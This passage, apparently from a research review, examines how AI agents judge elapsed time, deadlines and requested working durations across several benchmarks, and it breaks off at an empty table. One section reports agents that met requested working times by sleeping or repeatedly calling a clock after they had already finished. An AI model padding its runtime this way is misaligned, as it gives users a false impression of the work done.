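The results with time cues also count against a simple version of the idea that models copy human durations. Sol's forecasts were typically about three times too long, but its estimates for finished work didn't show the same bias when the transcript contained better evidence. Human durations may still influence an agent that has no other evidence. Garikaparthi describes the overestimates by GPT-5 and GPT-4o as human-plausible durations, and half an hour for a refactoring job does sound like the time a person would take. But GPT-5 also estimated 30 seconds for building a command-line tool, which is too short for a human programmer.

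The comparison between Replay and Scrubbed overstates the effect of removing the time cues, because the same step also removed the agents' encrypted reasoning. This matters most for the GPQA questions, where the errors were largest. To separate the two effects, the researchers could remove the reasoning and keep the timestamps. They could also leave the transcript complete and change the timestamps so that a ten-minute run appears to have lasted thirty. An agent that relies on the timestamps should then answer thirty minutes.

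Without time cues, the agents were not clearly better at estimating how long a finished task had taken than at forecasting how long it would take. Fable's deviation was about 2.6 for both its forecasts and its Scrubbed estimates. Astra's was 2.9 for forecasts and about 2.6 for Scrubbed estimates, while Sol's was 3.8 for forecasts and 5.4 for Scrubbed estimates. The comparison is rough because the forecasts covered all 222 tasks, and GPQA questions are a much smaller share of those than of the tasks in the Scrubbed estimates. On the longer tasks, where the transcript still listed what the agent had done, all three agents had deviations of 2 or less.

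Fable's error was about 1.4 even when the times were in the transcript, which a missing clock doesn't explain. Sol and Astra came much closer with the same kinds of evidence, so Fable may have overlooked some timestamps or used them poorly.

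## Time that passes between messages

When a user leaves a conversation and comes back to ask something else, the agent has to judge whether the information it found earlier is still correct. It computed nothing while the user was away, and the new message doesn't prompt it to look for times, as a question about how long a task took would.

Cheng and colleagues divide temporal blindness into two errors. Over-reliance means trusting an old result that may be out of date, as when a user asks what 200 shares would cost and the agent multiplies by a price it looked up three hours earlier. Under-reliance means repeating a lookup unnecessarily, as when the agent looks up the Earth's radius again.

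Relying on an outdated result is usually more harmful than repeating a lookup, which only wastes a little time and money. It is also harder to avoid without a clock. An agent needs to know roughly when it looked up a share price to judge whether the price is out of date, though it doesn't need this for a stable fact like the Earth's radius.

### How TicToc measures temporal blindness

Cheng and colleagues built the TicToc benchmark to measure how well agents decide between using an old result and calling a tool again. The first version, from October 2025, covered 34 scenarios and 12 models. They later expanded it to 76 scenarios and 18 models and published the paper at a conference in July 2026.

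GPT-4o wrote 50 candidate conversations for each scenario, based on examples the researchers wrote by hand. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed the flawed ones, which left 1,864. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result if that result was still accurate. The user might ask for the same information again, compare two items looked up separately, or ask whether a booking went through. The final question couldn't include hints such as "still" or "try again now", because they would reveal that time had passed.

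The researchers then made three versions of every conversation, which differ only in the gap before the final question. The length of the gap depends on how quickly the information changes.

| How quickly the information changes | Scenarios | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly or never | 29 | UN member states, product manuals | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
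| From time to time | 25 | Hotel rooms, weather forecasts | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within seconds or minutes | 22 | Auction prices, intensive-care monitors | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These are averages, and the actual gaps vary at random between one and six of the same unit, so a "3 hours" gap can last from one to six hours. For the earlier messages, the researchers generated plausible timestamps from typical reading, typing and text-generation speeds.

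Students and paid online workers judged whether the agent in each version should answer directly or make a new tool call. They could also say that they were unsure but leaned one way. At least five people judged each case. The researchers rejected a survey if the person repeatedly preferred a new tool call after a short gap but the old result after a longer one, because a result doesn't become more current as time passes.

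A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading. In the first version of TicToc, people clearly preferred a new tool call in 1,147 cases and the old result in only 232. An agent that called the tool every time would have agreed with them in 83% of cases without considering the time at all. Cheng and colleagues therefore calculate the agreement separately for each kind of case and average the two:

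normalized alignment rate = ½ × (TP ÷ (TP + FN) + TN ÷ (TN + FP))

Among cases where people preferred a tool call, TP is the number in which the agent made one and FN the number in which it didn't. Among cases where people preferred the old result, TN is the number in which the agent used it and FP the number in which it called the tool anyway.

Suppose people prefer a tool call in 100 cases and the old result in another 20. An agent that always calls the tool scores ½ × (100/100 + 0/20) = 50%, the same as random guessing. An agent that makes 70 of the 100 calls and correctly skips the call in 12 of the other 20 cases scores ½ × (70/100 + 12/20) = 65%.

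### What happened when the models could see the time

Without timestamps, most of the 18 models scored only slightly above 50%, and the best scored just over 60%. With timestamps on every message, none exceeded 65%. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral families. We can't tell from these results how the models of late 2026 would score.

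Difficulty with subtracting one time from another can't explain the low scores. When the researchers wrote the elapsed time into the message, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with timestamps alone, and the rest improved by at most 4 percentage points. (*ChronoState* (2026) instead supplies the elapsed time through a hidden channel outside the prompt.)

The models seem to have made little use of the timestamps, which appeared in fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces. A model can use information that doesn't appear in its trace, but the small improvement in scores suggests that this rarely happened. Qwen3-8B scored about the same with and without extended reasoning.

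In the first version of the test, timestamps made all 12 models call tools more often, both when people preferred a new call and when they didn't. The timestamps therefore worked partly as a general nudge to look things up, which lowered the scores of some smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they were using the length of the text to judge the age of the information. Conversations with more text also tend to span more time, so Cheng and colleagues compared conversations whose final gaps were similar, either around three minutes or around three days. The pattern remained in both groups, and scores were lower in the longest conversations. This is what we would expect if models use tokens as their unit of time, as Wang and colleagues propose. But the comparison didn't hold the type of scenario constant. Scenarios in which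 the agent can also make bookings may produce longer conversations and require more tool use, which could explain some of the pattern.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models. The human judges learned from their instructions that time matters, that a label showed the elapsed time, and that stock prices go out of date faster than a list of UN members. In the main test, the models received the timestamps but none of this advice.

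Cheng and colleagues gave the models similar advice in a separate test. A short reminder that the environment might change and that the model should be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt added worked examples. In one, a garden assistant that has found the soil wet doesn't need to check it again after five minutes, but should after four days. With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini improved substantially, while most other models improved little or not at all. Some of the strongest models could therefore make the judgement with worked examples, but they didn't make it unprompted.

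### Training small models on human preferences

Training worked much better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 50 of the scenarios. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make it more likely to produce the one people preferred. The models made large gains on the 26 scenarios held out for testing.

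The method takes account of how strongly people agreed. Each case has an average human score S, from 0 if everyone chose a direct answer to 3 if everyone chose a tool call, so 1.5 is a tie. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(m − δ), where δ = |S − 1.5|

Here m measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the other one, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. δ is close to 0 when people are almost evenly split and 1.5 when they are unanimous, so the model has to separate the two replies by more in unanimous cases before the loss becomes small.

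According to the paper, near-ties therefore contribute very little to training, but the formula reduces their influence less than this suggests. At the start of training, when m is 0, a near-tie moves the model about 60% as strongly as a unanimous case (0.5 against 0.82). The margin mainly makes training continue for longer on the clear cases.

The gains show that even small models can learn to use timestamps in this kind of decision. Real conversations would be a harder test, because GPT-4o wrote the 26 held-out scenarios by the same process as the training scenarios, with the same set of gap lengths. For example, a gap of a few seconds appears only with fast-changing information.

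### Coming back after a month

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on much longer breaks. In its main example, a user tells an assistant on 1 March about a health check booked for 6 May. The assistant's notes include the appointment, instructions to fast and bring a confirmation document, an unrelated invitation for another date, and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. The user later returns and asks how to plan the evening.

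If the user returns on 5 May, the assistant should help them prepare for the appointment the next morning. If they return on 5 June, the appointment has passed and the notes don't show whether they attended, so the assistant should neither give preparation advice nor assume that they went.

The researchers kept the notes and question the same and changed only the date on a simulated clock, usually to one day before the event or to 30 or 120 days after it. They collected 940 replies from five models, covering up to 19 kinds of event, such as visa interviews and thesis defences. All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese.

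The experiment also varied how the agent could learn the date. In the basic condition, the prompt left out the date, but the agent could call a clock. In the second, the prompt included the date. In the third, the harness had already called the clock and inserted its reading. The fourth added a note giving today's date, the date of the event and whether the event had passed. In the fifth, the user asked for advice as of a particular day.

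The four models that make their reasoning visible called the clock in 93.5% of replies (157 of 168) when the prompt left out the date, but in only 17.9% (30 of 168) when it included the date, so the calls were not just a fixed routine at the start of every reply. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock once in 42 replies.

Agents often gave outdated advice even after checking the clock. One day before the event, every reply that could be scored correctly treated it as upcoming. After the event, 42 of the 92 replies from agents that had checked the clock still treated it as upcoming. The table shows each model's results after the event. The denominators vary because the researchers left out replies without a clear label.

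| Model | Called the clock when the date was missing | Stale advice, date missing | Stale advice, date in the prompt | Stale advice, told the event had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 38 |
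| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 |

Most of the stale advice came after the model had inferred that the event was over. Su and colleagues examined 346 replies with visible reasoning from agents that had the date. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the event had passed, but 116 of those replies still helped the user prepare for it. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted that a health check had been a month earlier, then advised the user to write down the appointment time, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

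A longer break didn't make agents less likely to give stale advice. When the harness inserted the clock reading, 18 of 93 replies gave stale advice after 30 days, compared with 30 of 93 after 120 days.

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary conversations. The notes contained a plan for "tonight" and "tomorrow", and the user then asked about tonight, so the agent could copy an outdated answer from the notes. The replies were labelled by a language model that wasn't told which condition each came from. A second model's labels matched almost completely on which replies treated the event as upcoming (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93), but people didn't check the labels. The replies also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated 48 of the cases, only 35 received the same label every time.

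Agents that stopped treating the event as upcoming usually gave acceptable advice. The judge accepted 41 of the 47 such replies from agents that had checked the clock. The other six asked which event the user meant without suggesting anything for the evening.

### Getting the date, noticing that it matters and acting on it

The models in TicToc hardly ever mentioned the timestamps they were given, while most of those in the resumed conversations looked up the date. Both results can be true because getting the date, noticing that it affects earlier information, and changing the answer accordingly are separate steps.

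TicToc supplies the date, so it mainly tests whether the model treats the date as relevant. The final question gives little reason to do so. An agent can calculate the cost of 200 shares as soon as it finds a price in the conversation, and nothing in the question suggests that the price might be old. In contrast, the answer to a question about how to spend this evening plainly depends on the date, and the list of tools includes one called Clock.

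The models also differ, since the resumed conversations used later generations, which may be better at noticing the time in general. Running those models on TicToc would show how much of the contrast comes from the models rather than the question.

In the resumed conversations, different models failed at different points. qwen3-vl-plus didn't fetch the date, but when the prompt supplied it, the model gave stale advice in only 2 of 28 replies, which fits the missing-clock explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B fetched the date and reasoned correctly about it but still gave advice for an event that was over, so a missing clock can't explain their failures.

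Skill at simple date arithmetic didn't predict which models would fail. Both of those models scored 70 out of 70 on a separate test of direct questions about dates. In that test, qwen3-vl-plus classified only 1 of 14 past dates as past, yet it adapted its advice better than either of them once it had the date.

A note telling the models that the event had passed eliminated the stale advice. Su and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out how the date relates to the event. But in their own reasoning data, the models had nearly always worked this out already. The note may instead have helped by showing that the relation mattered for the answer, or by putting the conclusion in the prompt, where it could counter the old plan.

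DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave no stale advice in any condition, while its predecessor, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave it in most replies when the date was missing. So the failure to act on the date isn't a permanent limit of language models, but the study can't show which change between the two versions removed it.

### When a model takes its training period for the present

The longest gap is between the end of a model's training and its use. Its training text stops at a cutoff date, and without other information the model tends to treat that time as the present.

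In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also had them continue phrases such as "In 2022 there". A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future. A model's implied current year is the first year for which it prefers "is" or "will". In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of only ten months.

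Putting a date in the prompt changed the year a model stated much more easily than the year its verb tenses implied. The researchers gave a small OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned on prompts that stated the year, 351 different target years between 1900 and 2250. It named the right year for 94.6% of them, but its verb tenses matched the target for only 1.7%. Larger models sometimes did better. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the target year, and its tenses matched it 53.3% of the time. Most of the targets were decades away from the training data, so the test was much harder than moving a model forward by a year. The test also doesn't show that the tenses affect how an agent behaves.

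In everyday use, some models have gotten the current year wrong. In April 2025, a user reported in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that Google's model had attributed 2025 timestamps to a faulty computer clock. The next month, Android Authority (2025) confirmed that the AI summaries in Google Search answered "Is it 2025?" with the correct day and month but the year 2024. Google announced a fix, but TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* reported that the wrong year still appeared occasionally.

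Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a similar case from November 2025, in which an early version of Gemini 3 accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year. The model's training data ended in 2024, and it accepted the date only after it could search the web.

Search results didn't always correct a model's mistake about the date. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes Gemini 3 Pro receiving the date, 12 February 2026, along with real news from the web. In its reasoning, the model described the search results as "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing it. It then decided to answer as if the news were real, and its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the mistake mostly wasted time and tokens. In the resumed conversations, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned correctly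 but gave wrong advice.

A model can also fail to search at all. In January 2026, a few hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a *Wired* editor asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it denied that it had happened. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's chatbot did not, according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Failing to search is a larger-scale form of over-reliance, in which the model relies on its training data rather than on an old tool result.

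## Deadlines and requested working times

A user who tells an agent "you have an hour" usually wants the work within the hour and is happy to get it after ten minutes. A user who writes "keep improving this for an hour" wants the agent to use the whole hour. If R is the agent's runtime and T is the stated time, a deadline requires

R ≤ T

and a requested working time requires

R ≈ T

An agent that stops after ten minutes can meet a one-hour deadline, but it doesn't meet a request to work for an hour. A runtime of an hour doesn't prove that the agent worked for an hour, though, because the agent could finish after ten minutes and then run a command that sleeps for fifty.

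An agent with a deadline has to settle for a good enough result before time runs out. If a user instead asks it to work for a set time, it has to continue past the point where it would normally stop, which Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call duration-following.

### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) studied deadlines by having two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer. One played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to agree on seven terms, such as salary, location and starting date. Each had a private table showing how many points each option was worth. The candidate could earn up to 4,000 points from holiday and 1,200 from the starting date, and these values were reversed for the manager. Both therefore gained if the manager gave ten days' holiday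 in return for an early start. Either side could instead take an outside offer worth 4,500 points.

The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. The clock ran while a model generated its message, and the researchers then deducted the time a person would need to say the message aloud at 150 words per minute. Both agents always knew this rule and the total time. In half of the negotiations, each incoming message also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

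The main results come from the chat version of GPT-5.1, which ran in ChatGPT in November 2025. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each time limit and condition.

| Time limit | Deals when agents knew only the total | Deals when agents saw the time left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |
| All | 4% | 32% |

The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. In both conditions, the opening offers were worth about 20,100 points to the two sides combined, and the negotiations were about 630 words long. But the odds that an agent accepted an offer were 6.4 times as high with the countdown, after adjusting for the time limit and the offer's value to that agent.

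The simulated speaking time doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers removed it and shortened the limits, the countdown raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 1% to 84% with a 30-second limit. With limits of two minutes or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded with or without the countdown. The countdown also appeared to help in a harder scenario about hiring an animator, but this is weak evidence because the agents there never reached a deal more than 5% of the time.

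### What the turn limits rule out

Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the agents had failed because they negotiated badly or because they needed more messages than the time allowed. They replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total. The agents then reached a deal in about 99% of negotiations, even with only five messages. In the few that ended without a deal, an agent had deliberately taken the outside offer.

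The chat version of GPT-5.1 could therefore settle the contract in five messages. Under the time limits, its negotiations averaged 6.7 messages without the countdown and 7.3 with it, so most of them were probably long enough to reach a deal.

This doesn't prove that the agents had lost track of the time, because a message limit is easier to handle than a time limit in several ways. An agent can count the messages in the conversation, each one counts the same however long it is, and it's clear which one is last. Under a time limit, a longer argument leaves less time for the reply, and an agent may not know whether it will get another turn. Sehgal and colleagues therefore use the comparison to rule out poor negotiating as the main cause, and don't treat it as a test in which only the time limit differs.

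Two thirds of the negotiations still failed when a countdown showed the agents exactly how much time they had. Shorter messages would have left time for more offers, but the agents cut theirs only from 93 words to 87. Some of the failures therefore came from the lack of a clock, and others from agents making poor use of the time they were shown.

### Reminders, urgency and counting words

A countdown shows the agent how much time is left, but it also draws the agent's attention to the deadline at every turn. Three further tests help to separate these effects.

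In one condition, each incoming message began with a warning that the deadline was approaching and an instruction to act urgently. This produced more deals than the countdown did, most clearly at 360 seconds, even though it didn't include the time left. The agents could evidently hurry when told to. However, the warning appeared from the first reply onwards, when most of the time remained, so an agent could obey it without adapting to the time. The warning may have made the agents readier to accept any reasonable offer. Testing it without a deadline would show whether this explains the extra deals.

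The other two tests date from May 2026. In the first, each message began with a reminder of the total time. In the second, the agents were prompted to work out the time left themselves by dividing the number of words exchanged so far by 2.5 words per second and subtracting the result from the total. OpenAI can change which model the chat version's name refers to, so the researchers repeated the original conditions alongside each test. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

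| Model | Addition | Total time only | With the addition | Time left shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | Reminder of the total | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder of the total | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder of the total | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1 (chat version) | Self-tracking | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-tracking | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
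| GPT-5-mini | Self-tracking | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The reminders helped much less than the countdown, so the countdown must do more than remind the model of the deadline. The self-tracking result for GPT-5.1 is more surprising. A model usually can't convert text into seconds because it doesn't know its own speed, but here the prompt gave a speaking rate. GPT-5.1 could have roughly estimated the time from the start, yet it seems to have done so only when instructed.

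Self-tracking didn't help GPT-5-mini, perhaps partly because the formula counts speaking time but not the time the model spends generating text. In the original experiment, GPT-5-mini's negotiations averaged 378 words, which take 151 seconds to say. The average limit was 300 seconds and most of the negotiations ran out of time, so the formula would have counted only about half of the time used. For the chat version of GPT-5.1, which averaged 627 words, it would have counted about 250 seconds. The difference arises because GPT-5-mini wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per message, compared with 65 for GPT-5.1.

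The formula can't be the only problem. When the researchers removed the speaking time, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 98% of 240-second negotiations without self-tracking, but only 21% with it. The model may have spent too much of the 240 seconds calculating the time.

Models that spend a long time on each message have little chance to use a countdown. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only 2.5 messages per negotiation. The standard version of GPT-5.1 reasoned little but wrote messages of about 216 words, which take 86 seconds each to say. Both had success rates below 4% even with the countdown. The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in just under a third of negotiations with or without the countdown. No people took part, so we don't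 know how well they would negotiate if they knew the total time but couldn't see a clock.

### Working for the time requested

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents work for as long as they are asked to, using the same three agents and 222 tasks as their main forecasting experiment. They ended each task prompt with an instruction that began "Please work on this task for a full", followed by a length of time, and that asked the agent to complete the task as well as it could over that period.

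Each agent attempted every task three times, in separate sessions with a different requested time in each. Each requested time was usually four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes for a science question. The times were meant to include one that might be too short for the task and another that was more than enough. Across all tasks, they ranged from one minute to 60 hours, though only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

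The agents were free to stop early or late. The researchers ended a run only if it reached twice the longest time requested for that task, a cutoff the agents didn't know about. In the table, a run is listed as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 0.90 |
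| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 0.58 |
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 0.24 |

Astra's misses were mostly small. Of its 247 runs outside the 5% band, 226 ended late, typically by about 15%, or 11 seconds on a 75-second request. Most of these late runs were on the shortest request for the task. Sol overran 91% of the shortest requests but was on time for 64% of the longest. Fable's misses were much larger and went in both directions. It overran 79% of the shortest requests, with a median runtime of 1.8 times the request, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, with a median of 0.3 times the request.

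### How much longer an agent works when asked

The within-task slope measures how strongly an agent's runtime responds to the request. It is the slope in

log(runtime) = constant for the task + slope × log(requested time)

As with the compression exponent for forecasts, a slope of 1 means runtime grows in proportion to the requested time, and a slope of 0 means the request makes no difference. A 16-fold increase in the requested time multiplies runtime by 16 to the power of the slope, which is about 12 for Astra, 5 for Sol and 1.9 for Fable.

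The separate constant for each task matters because the researchers requested more time for harder tasks. An agent that ignored every request would still run longer on a research project than on a science question, so it would appear to follow the longer request. Fable's slope is 0.59 when all tasks share one constant, but 0.24 when each task has its own and only runs of the same task are compared.

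When asked to work on one science question for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, Astra took 1.4, 5.2 and 20.2 minutes. Fable took about 1.5 minutes when asked for 1.25, but only about half a minute when asked for 5 or 20.

Fable adjusted its runtime to the requested time much more on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. Its slope was 0.77 on the five such benchmarks, including ProgramBench and PaperBench, compared with 0.16 on the other 13. As with forecasts, slope doesn't measure accuracy. On one programming contest problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Runtime grew roughly in proportion to the request, but each run used only 30% to 41% of the requested time.

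### A resemblance to Vierordt's law

The pattern of running too long on short requests and too briefly on long ones resembles an old finding about human timing. In 1868 the German physiologist Karl Vierordt published experiments in which he was usually the only subject. An assistant marked an interval with two clicks, and Vierordt clicked again when he judged that the same interval had passed. He tended to make short intervals too long and long ones too short. This tendency, which also appears when people estimate durations, is now called Vierordt's law.

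Glasauer and Shi (2021), in *The origin of Vierordt’s law*, reanalysed one of Vierordt’s tables, which summarises 1,104 trials. His reproductions were 14.7% too long for intervals averaging 0.2 seconds and 8.1% too short for those averaging 8.9 seconds. The errors changed from too long to too short at a little over two seconds.

They trace the pattern to the order of the trials. Vierordt's assistant chose intervals of arbitrary length, so a long one could follow a short one. In their model, a person's estimate is a weighted average of the current interval and an expectation built up from earlier ones, which pulls the estimate towards those earlier intervals. The model reproduced Vierordt's data closely. It also predicted smaller errors when the same intervals change gradually from trial to trial, and an experiment with 14 volunteers supported this. In 1930 Herbert Woodrow tested only one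 interval per day and found no consistent pattern of this kind.

That explanation can't apply directly to Fable, because each AgentTime run started in a fresh session with a single request. There were no earlier requests to pull its runtime towards. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko offer a simpler explanation, which is that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs. If N is its natural runtime, then

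runtime ÷ requested time ≈ N ÷ requested time

This ratio is above 1 when the user asks for less than N and below 1 when the user asks for more. In a finance task from Terminal-Bench, for example, Fable took 12, 16 and 18 minutes when asked for 4, 15 and 60. The first run took three times as long as requested, and the last took less than a third of the requested time. The middle run counts as on time, but probably only because the request was close to the time Fable needed anyway. An agent could produce this pattern without misjudging any interval.

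The size of the errors also differs. The first and last rows of Vierordt's table give a slope of about 0.94 on a logarithmic scale, so his reproductions grew almost in proportion to the intervals. His slope is much closer to Astra's than to Fable's.

The simpler explanation doesn't fully account for the open-ended tasks, where Fable did work longer when asked. The researchers could test it further using the runtimes they recorded without a requested time. If it is right, Fable's runs should switch from too long to too short when the requested time is near its natural runtime for that task. If the timing error didn't depend on the task, the switch would happen at about the same requested time for every task.

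### Why having a clock wasn't enough

All three agents could check the time in every run, so a missing clock can't explain why Astra kept time and Fable didn't.

The difference between the models could have come from their harnesses, since Astra normally ran in Codex and Fable in Claude Code. To check, the researchers ran each model in the other's harness on 18 exam questions and 16 tasks that required tools, with requested working times of up to 80 minutes. The table compares the same 98 runs for each model.

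| Model | Harness | On time | Deviation | Within-task slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |

Codex raised the slope of both models by about 0.15, but the gap between the models was about 0.7 in either harness, so the model accounts for most of the difference. Astra's drop from 61% to 27% on time may exaggerate the effect of the harness, because the swapped runs also went through a different provider. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through that provider, only 7 were on time, compared with 12 before. All of Astra's misses in Claude Code were late. Its steps there took a median of 25 seconds, which makes it hard to end a 75-second run within the four seconds allowed.

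Fable's use of the clock explains some of its overruns. On a chemistry question with a 75-second request, Fable in Codex thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time. It then noted that it could pace itself against the 75-second window, as if the window were just beginning, and answered at about 15 minutes. Without a reading from the start, it couldn't subtract the time it had already used. Even counting from its first check, Fable took about five minutes, so the late check wasn't its only mistake.

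Early stopping needs a different explanation. An agent that answers a question in half a minute when asked to work for 20 minutes can tell without a precise clock that it has time left. It has either overlooked the instruction or decided that finishing the answer matters more than using the requested time. For a question with one right answer, many users would agree with that decision.

### Keeping time without being able to forecast it

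Astra's typical error was a factor of 1.18 when following a requested time and 2.9 when forecasting how long it would take when no time was requested. An agent following a requested time can check the clock after each step and continue until the time is up. But it has to make a forecast before it starts, so checking the clock doesn't help.

An agent that checks the clock after each step can overrun by the length of its last step, however much time was requested. This fits Astra's results on the science question described above, where it overran by roughly ten seconds for each of the three requested times. Ten seconds is 13% of 75 seconds but less than 1% of 20 minutes, which would explain why most of Astra's late runs were on the shortest requests. Its accuracy therefore shows that it uses a clock well, which doesn't require an internal sense of duration.

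### On time but not working

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also examined what the agents were doing towards the end. They counted a run as still working if its result changed during the last fifth of the time, or if a job the task needed was running. They classified 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that required tools.

- In 11 runs, Astra was still working.
- In 24, it was re-checking work it had already done.
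- In 14, it appeared to have finished and explicitly slept until the time was up.

All four of Fable's on-time runs counted as working, while 3 of Sol's 13 ended in sleep. These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks. A wider sample of 158 Astra runs, which adds exam questions and runs that missed the requested time, had no further cases of sleeping, so the overall rate of sleeping in that sample was 9%.

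Sleeping is easy to identify because the agent has to run a command to do it. Re-checking is harder to judge, since a second look can find a real mistake. In one run, Fable was asked to spend 75 seconds on a science question. It had an answer after about 20 seconds, then padded the run by calling the clock repeatedly until the time had passed.

The instruction may have encouraged some of this behaviour by asking for a full period of work even on tasks the agent could finish sooner. An agent with nothing left to improve can stop early, invent more work or wait. Stopping and explaining why would probably be most useful, but the study didn't measure whether agents told the user they had finished early or waited. An agent's control over its own runtime also matters for safety, because the agent could use it in ways its users did not intend.

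### When more time improves the result

The longest working time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the extra time usually didn't change the score. Each agent's score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks, rose on 23% to 25%, and fell on roughly 13%. Each agent ran only once per requested time, so some of these changes were probably due to chance.

One reason is that many of the tasks left little room for improvement. About a quarter were exam questions, and Astra answered correctly in 96% of its runs on one of the two question sets. Longer requested times could still help a great deal on individual tasks. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

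Extra time matters much more on hard, open-ended tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering problems, such as designing an electric aircraft and speeding up database software, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of the best achievable result. The researchers also ran six models with limits as short as 1/128 of the full time, and all six scored higher with more time.

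These were deadlines, so agents could stop early, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked almost up to the limit. Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of each limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 used 60% to 75%. An agent that always uses about the same share of its limit has a slope close to 1, so both Claude models adapted their runtime to the stated time much more than Fable 5.1 did in AgentTime. Fable 5.2 is a newer model, but the tasks probably matter too, since Fable 5.1 also responded strongly to requests on open-ended work.

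Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every time limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

Cole and colleagues then tested whether the number in the prompt affects the work even when the agent never runs out of time. They told Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the aircraft task. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, and no run in either group reached its limit, so the groups differed only in the stated limit. The eight-hour runs scored 14.3 points higher. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour.

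Opus therefore treated the deadline partly as a sign of how much work the user expected. A user who shortens a deadline to get an answer sooner may get a less thorough answer, even if the agent would have finished in time anyway. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same number of hours on the aircraft task and scored the same with an eight-hour limit as with a sixteen-hour limit.

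## Clocks, prompts and training as remedies

A remedy can change the text a model reads, the instructions it follows, how the time enters its computation, or the behaviour its training rewards. None of these lets an agent keep a promise to act later, because that requires a tool that can restart it. The table shows which of the other errors each remedy could reduce.

| Remedy | What it could improve | What it doesn't change |
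|---|---|---|
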